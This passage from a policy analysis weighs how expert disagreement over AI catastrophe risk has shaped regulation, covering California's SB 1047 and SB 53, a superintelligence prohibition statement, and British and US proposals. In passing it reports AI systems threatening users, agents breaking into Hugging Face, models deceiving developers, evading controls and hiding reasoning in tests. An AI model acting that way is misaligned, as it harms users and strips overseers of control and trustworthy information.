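Sunstein has since considered AI more directly in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which is about cases where nobody can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. AI may be one such case. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health and wealth. Despite these risks on both sides, Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable, including for AI, when a catastrophe is a genuine possibility, its probability is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn.

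### Whether climate policy waited for consensus

Some opponents of early regulation want better evidence before governments do anything drastic. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes an article by Bommasani and sixteen others, who want risks to "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". It also quotes the investor Martin Casado, who would keep existing rules until people understand what risks AI poses beyond those of other computer systems.

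Climate policy doesn't fit this approach well, because governments began to act well before scientists were as sure as they are today that humans are warming the planet. The table compares the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments, with the main treaties.

| What the IPCC had concluded | What governments then agreed |
|---|---|
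| 1990: emissions will warm the planet, but clear detection of the effect is probably at least a decade away | 1992: a framework convention on climate change |
| 1995: the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on the climate | 1997: the Kyoto Protocol, with binding targets for industrialised countries |
| 2013: humans are extremely likely to be the main cause of recent warming | 2015: the Paris Agreement, under which every country submits a plan |
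| 2021: human influence on warming is unequivocal | |

The 1992 convention contains a version of the precautionary principle, in almost the same words as the Rio Declaration. It required countries to publish inventories of their emissions and promote research, but it set no binding limits on emissions. Governments therefore acted before there was as much agreement as there is today, but they waited for stronger evidence before accepting binding limits.

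The delay in acting on climate change was harmful, because emissions kept rising and much of the warming they caused will last for centuries. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time", as Casper and colleagues recount. Someone could have accepted his argument and still supported everything the climate convention required.

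Critics of AI regulation can fairly reply that climate scientists in 1992, although they could not yet separate human warming from natural variation, knew more about their subject than AI researchers know about loss of control. AI researchers may be decades away from a comparable understanding. But AI systems improve noticeably within months, while the climate changes over decades, so governments may have much less time to wait for better evidence.

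Casper and colleagues add that demanding too much evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court. A government that waits for evidence may therefore be waiting for companies to publish information they have good reasons to withhold.

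Casper and colleagues' solution depends on distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how developers do their work, much as a food company must print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they think poor understanding is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because process regulation is how governments get better evidence.

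They list fifteen measures of this kind, including registering advanced models, having outsiders assess them and reporting serious incidents. They judged that, as of February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors.

Casper and colleagues slightly understate the burden. They call the harm from requiring developers to register their models "practically negligible", which is believable, but an independent assessment takes much more work than registering. They reply that leading companies have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list, but that is less reassuring for a small company that has made no such promise.

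Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and report that five of the Bommasani article's seventeen authors had business interests that it did not disclose. Readers should know about those interests, but having them does not make the argument wrong. Bommasani and colleagues demanded strong evidence only for highly committal policies, and Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules. The two groups are therefore closer on the main policy question than the tobacco comparison suggests.

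### Which measures the objections rule out

The claim that climate policy waited for consensus is mostly false, but the weaker claim that measures that cost more should have stronger evidence behind them is reasonable. The other three objections are also much stronger against some measures than others.

| Measure | Does it depend on a disputed probability? | How much does it restrict people who reject the danger? | Could it do lasting harm? |
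|---|---|---|---|
| Registering models and reporting incidents | Hardly | Very little | Unlikely |
| Mandatory safety tests by outsiders | Somewhat | Moderately | Unlikely, if small developers can afford them |
| A pause of fixed length | Yes | A great deal, for a limited time | Possibly, if less careful developers catch up |
| A ban on new open models | Yes | A great deal | Yes, by concentrating power in a few companies |
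| An indefinite ban on more capable AI | Yes | A great deal | Yes, by withholding AI's benefits and protections |

None of the objections is a good reason to reject registration or incident reporting, which would be useful even if the risk of extinction were zero. Narayanan and Kapoor support mandatory incident reporting and say greater transparency would help regardless of who is right about AI. Independent tests are harder to justify, but the incidents of 2026 are a reason for them that a sceptic about extinction can accept.

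A ban on open models or on more capable AI faces all three objections. Its supporters would need to show that the danger is considerably more than plausible and that the ban would not create a comparable danger. A short pause is easier to defend because a government can end it, but its value still depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is and on what people could learn during the pause. Disagreement among experts therefore most weakens the case for the measures that the most worried experts consider necessary.

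## How lawmakers and campaigners have used expert disagreement

California's politicians have twice had to decide what to do about AI catastrophe while leading researchers argued about it in public. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a much weaker bill, SB 53, a year later. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both.

SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have had to adopt safety protocols before training such a model and be able to shut it down completely. The developer would also have needed an independent auditor and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

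### Rival letters about SB 1047

On 7 August 2024, prominent people on opposite sides of the debate wrote to California politicians about the bill. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum" in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, asked Wiener to put the bill aside for further study in a letter published by the committee's Democrats (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

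In their letters, the four professors and Lofgren all acknowledged that the science was unsettled. The professors wrote that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to make safety testing necessary. Lofgren wrote that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. She cited a paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor and others.

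The professors added that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But a company with a harmless model would still have to pay the auditor, so it would have a reason to object. Lofgren's best point was that the standardised tests the bill relied on did not yet exist. Even if the danger were real, a duty to run tests nobody has designed may remove very little risk, which lowers r in the break-even formula.

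Lofgren did support the bill's protections for whistleblowers and its plan for public computing facilities. The case for these measures depends little on which experts are right about catastrophe.

Yann LeCun and the Berkeley professors Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez were among 228 people, many of them founders, investors and engineers, who signed an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill. The signatories wanted regulation "grounded in evidence" but did not mention that experts disagreed. One of them, John Bradley, raised the disagreement in a separate message to Newsom. He wrote that there was "enough disagreement" to respect the opposition of "brilliant AI thinkers" and pause the effort. Hinton and Bengio also fit that description, but they supported the bill, so respecting their views would have meant signing it.

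Other opponents had objections unrelated to the probability of catastrophe. NetChoice (2024), a trade association, published a joint letter complaining that the bill regulated how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them. The researchers also disagreed partly about the bill itself. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) disagreed with Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, about whether it would be a good law. A researcher could think the danger real and still oppose SB 1047, so the lists of signatories are a poor guide to opinion about the risk.

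### The reasons for the veto

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) did not mention expert disagreement. He gave three main reasons for rejecting the bill:

- It covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.
- It ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting.
- It was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

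A weak version of the precautionary principle allows a government to reject a badly aimed law. The only excuse it rules out is that the science is incomplete, and Newsom's demand for a trajectory analysis comes close to using that excuse. He did not say what the analysis would have to find, so nobody could tell when the evidence would be good enough.

The demand was also hard for this bill to meet. A legislative analysis quoted by Druzin and colleagues described the bill's purpose as preventing harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Researchers can study the trend that leads to such models but can't test the models themselves.

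Newsom nevertheless agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener's description is fair, since Newsom's complaint about smaller models is a reason for a broader law.

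Lofgren welcomed the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), repeating that rules about AI risk should rest on "empirical data". Her letter and Newsom's message both use the phrase "demonstrable risks to public safety". Nobody can demonstrate human extinction in advance, so a strict reading of that standard would exclude the worst harm, however likely it was. A looser reading would count evidence of steps towards extinction, such as AI agents evading controls.

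Two weeks earlier, Tokson, who supported the bill, had accepted that a government might reasonably reject AI regulation if it expected the lost benefits to outweigh the harm prevented. Newsom worried about curtailing innovation, but he offered no such comparison.

### The California report

Newsom asked Li and two other academics to lead a study of how the state should govern advanced AI. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Gonzalez, who had asked for the veto, was a senior adviser. The reviewers of the draft included Stoica, who had also asked for the veto; Bengio and Lessig, who had opposed it; and Arvind Narayanan.

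This group wrote that powerful AI could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, that experts disagree on how probable this is, and that California "nonetheless" needs to develop ways to govern the technology. It reported that some experts expected dangers such as loss of control and AI-enabled biological attacks to be decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months.

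Because the evidence was "inconclusive", Bommasani and colleagues then recommended measures that would produce more of it, including disclosure by companies, assessments by outsiders and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Lofgren had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence. Her approach leaves open who will do the further study, whereas the report's would make companies share what they know.

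Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers, had earlier led the article calling for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt highly committal policies. The two positions are compatible because publishing a safety plan involves little commitment.

The report also counts simulations, theory and comparisons with the past as evidence, alongside observed harms, on the grounds that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. That example is too easy, because physicists agree about what a bomb would do, and the report's history of the internet is more useful. In 1988 a student's program called the Morris worm disabled or compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had warned about such weaknesses for years, but governments dealt with individual incidents and never fixed the underlying design, which later became very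 hard to change.

Early choices can lock in bad rules as well as bad technology, so the worm supports acting early only if the early action is sensible. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that inaction would be extremely harmful if the people warning of the most extreme risks were right, but added that they did not know whether those people were right.

### What survived in SB 53

Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the report's recommendations into law. The Assembly committee's analysis for a September 2025 hearing notes "considerable disagreement among experts" about how dangerous rogue or deceptive AI is, partly because the evidence, though growing, is limited. The analysis also quotes the Safety Report on the evidence dilemma. It does not treat the disagreement as a reason to reject the bill.

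| Duty or power | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers adopt protocols before training | Large developers publish a plan and follow it, but set their own standards |
| Complete shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | Dropped |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Independent audits | Required | Dropped |
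| State regulator | A new Board of Frontier Models | None, though a state department advises on whom the law should cover |
| Checks on customers who rent computing power | Required | Dropped |
| Maximum penalty for developers | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Included, but not for contractors |
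| Plan for public computing facilities | Included | Included |

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Someone who thinks human extinction from AI is impossible can still think an AI-assisted attack might kill more than 50 people, so the case for the law does not depend on resolving the disagreement about extinction.

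The committee had earlier approved a stronger version of SB 53, which required independent audits from 2030 and set a maximum penalty of $10 million. The committee attributes the cuts to opponents' concerns, and the business groups that wanted changes wrote mainly about trade secrets, paperwork and the size of the fines. They mentioned disagreement about risk only once, arguing that researchers may not agree on which actions are dangerous enough for a whistleblower to report. Expert disagreement therefore does not explain why lawmakers removed the audits, and the state's own experts had recommended outside assessment.

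Another cut made the law less useful for gathering evidence. Lawmakers narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, so a developer that loses control of a model has to report it under that category only if someone is hurt or killed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 didn't hurt or kill anyone. A developer in that position might still have to report under a separate category for models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Experts disagree about what would demonstrate that, so companies have room to decide that an incident doesn't count.

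*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to learn of violations. Newsom, by contrast, described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. The Assembly committee had approved the stronger version by 10 votes to none, so disagreement among experts did not prevent the committee's members from agreeing on disclosure.

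### A prohibition until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The *Statement* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would do it safely and keep the technology under control. By July 2026 the *Statement* had 71,390 signatures.

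The Statement reverses the usual effect of disagreement by requiring companies to stop development while scientists argue about whether AI is dangerous. If a government instead waits for scientists to agree on the danger before regulating, companies can carry on in the meantime. The Statement's strong version of the precautionary principle is demanding because developers need the agreement of scientists in general, whereas a company that wants to sell a medicine only has to satisfy a regulator.

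Nobody has defined "broad scientific consensus". Suppose it meant that 90% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 42% did. The comparison is rough because the survey did not cover a superintelligence built under strict safeguards, but opinion would probably have to shift a long way to reach 90%. In the adversarial collaboration, both the sceptics and the concerned participants gave only a 5% chance that most experts would accept even a theoretical solution to AI alignment by 2030. The Statement sets a higher bar, since it requires agreement that development *will* be safe, which depends on how carefully companies behave as well as on whether a safe method exists.

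Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, denies that it is a ban in the usual sense. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes him as saying that it simply requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers see as having a significant chance of causing extinction. Russell is right that the prohibition can be lifted, but lifting it takes a broad consensus, which a developer cannot secure by its own efforts in the way it could meet a safety standard. A few determined people who doubt that the technology is safe might not prevent that consensus, but a sizeable minority could keep the prohibition in place for decades.

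The objections to strong precaution apply fully here. Sunstein argues that precautions carry risks of their own, which in this case would include leaving uncured the diseases that superintelligence might have cured. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy also applies, since the prohibition would bind people who reasonably reject the belief behind it. Supporters can reply that the Statement does not restrict ordinary AI tools, which could provide many of the medical benefits. How much humanity would lose then depends on what superintelligence could do that those tools could not, and there is no agreed answer to that question either.

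The prohibition's scope is also unclear. The Statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release says "most" cognitive tasks. A system could easily meet the looser definition years before the stricter one.

The campaign's publicity is less careful than the Statement. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence and that "experts want to ban it". The 95% seems to come from a poll in which 5% supported the current unregulated development, but someone can want regulation without opposing the race. More relevantly, 64% in the same poll thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Some experts do want a ban, but others, such as LeCun, dismiss the danger. The Statement would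 hardly need to make expert agreement a condition if experts already agreed.

### Britain in late 2026

AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports a letter in which Darren Jones, a former British Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty to regulate AI. Jones wrote that opinions ranged from the end of humanity to "marketing hype" and that "either way, governments must now step in". This argument supports only measures that would be worthwhile in both cases. If the warnings are just hype, investors need protection from misleading claims, but a treaty to stop a superintelligence is unnecessary.

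Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026 that he wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That principle does not depend on any estimate of how likely people are to lose control.

Burnham spoke a day after receiving a letter from the leaders of the AI Security Institute. In *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, Faisal (2026) quotes them as writing that there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems. They also wrote that nobody knows how to make a model consistently do what its developers intend. Like the UN panel's statement about guarantees, both claims are about missing proof of safety, so experts can accept them regardless of how likely they think catastrophe is.

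Burnham proposed something much milder than a halt to building more capable systems, though missing proof of safety, taken strictly, would be a reason for one. He hopes to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles to come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September.

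Burnham also pointed to present harm, saying there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Such an attack is a good reason to improve security, but it is little evidence about whether AI systems will escape human control.

### The bills in Congress

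Members of the US Congress have proposed stronger measures than Burnham has. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others in unintended ways. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

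Under the provisions that Transformer describes, officials would decide whether a particular model was too dangerous, and none of the provisions depends on experts agreeing about the probability of catastrophe. This question is narrower than the one in the surveys, and evaluators can collect evidence about it. But the old disagreement could return when officials interpret the results. If a model hides its reasoning in a test, a worried evaluator may see an early sign of loss of control, while a sceptic may see a fault that training will fix. The law would still need a rule for what happens when they disagree. An unresolved dispute would lead to release if the company may release the model unless officials prove it dangerous, and to delay if the company needs approval first.

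### From disclosure to prohibition

The measures below run roughly from the cheapest and easiest to undo to the most costly and hardest.

| Measure | Cost to developers | How easily a government could reverse it | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans and test results | Low | Easily | Law in California |
| Reporting incidents | Low | Easily | Law in California, with a narrow definition of an incident |
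| Independent audits or government testing | Moderate | Fairly easily | Vetoed in SB 1047, cut from SB 53, proposed in Congress |
| Approval before release, or a power to block release | High | The rule is easy to repeal, but nobody can recover the lost time | SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models vetoed, stronger powers proposed in Congress |
| Prohibition on superintelligence | Very high | With difficulty, if lifting it requires scientific consensus | Demanded in the Statement |

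Expert disagreement has not prevented disclosure or incident-reporting requirements. In California it helped the case for them, because the state's experts wanted companies to provide evidence that might resolve the disagreement. SB 53's proposed audit requirement failed, but its opponents' stated objections were mostly to cost and confidentiality risks.

Disagreement among experts seems to become decisive when a bill would give somebody the power to stop a release. Newsom demanded better evidence when SB 1047 would have prohibited companies from releasing certain models, and a year later he signed a bill that left release decisions to the companies. These are only two bills and one governor, and SB 1047 had other costly duties that might have led to a veto anyway. Newsom also asked for evidence, never for consensus, so how much the experts' disagreement influenced him is partly a guess.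 The bills in Congress will be a better test, because they would give officials the power to stop releases while experts are still divided.
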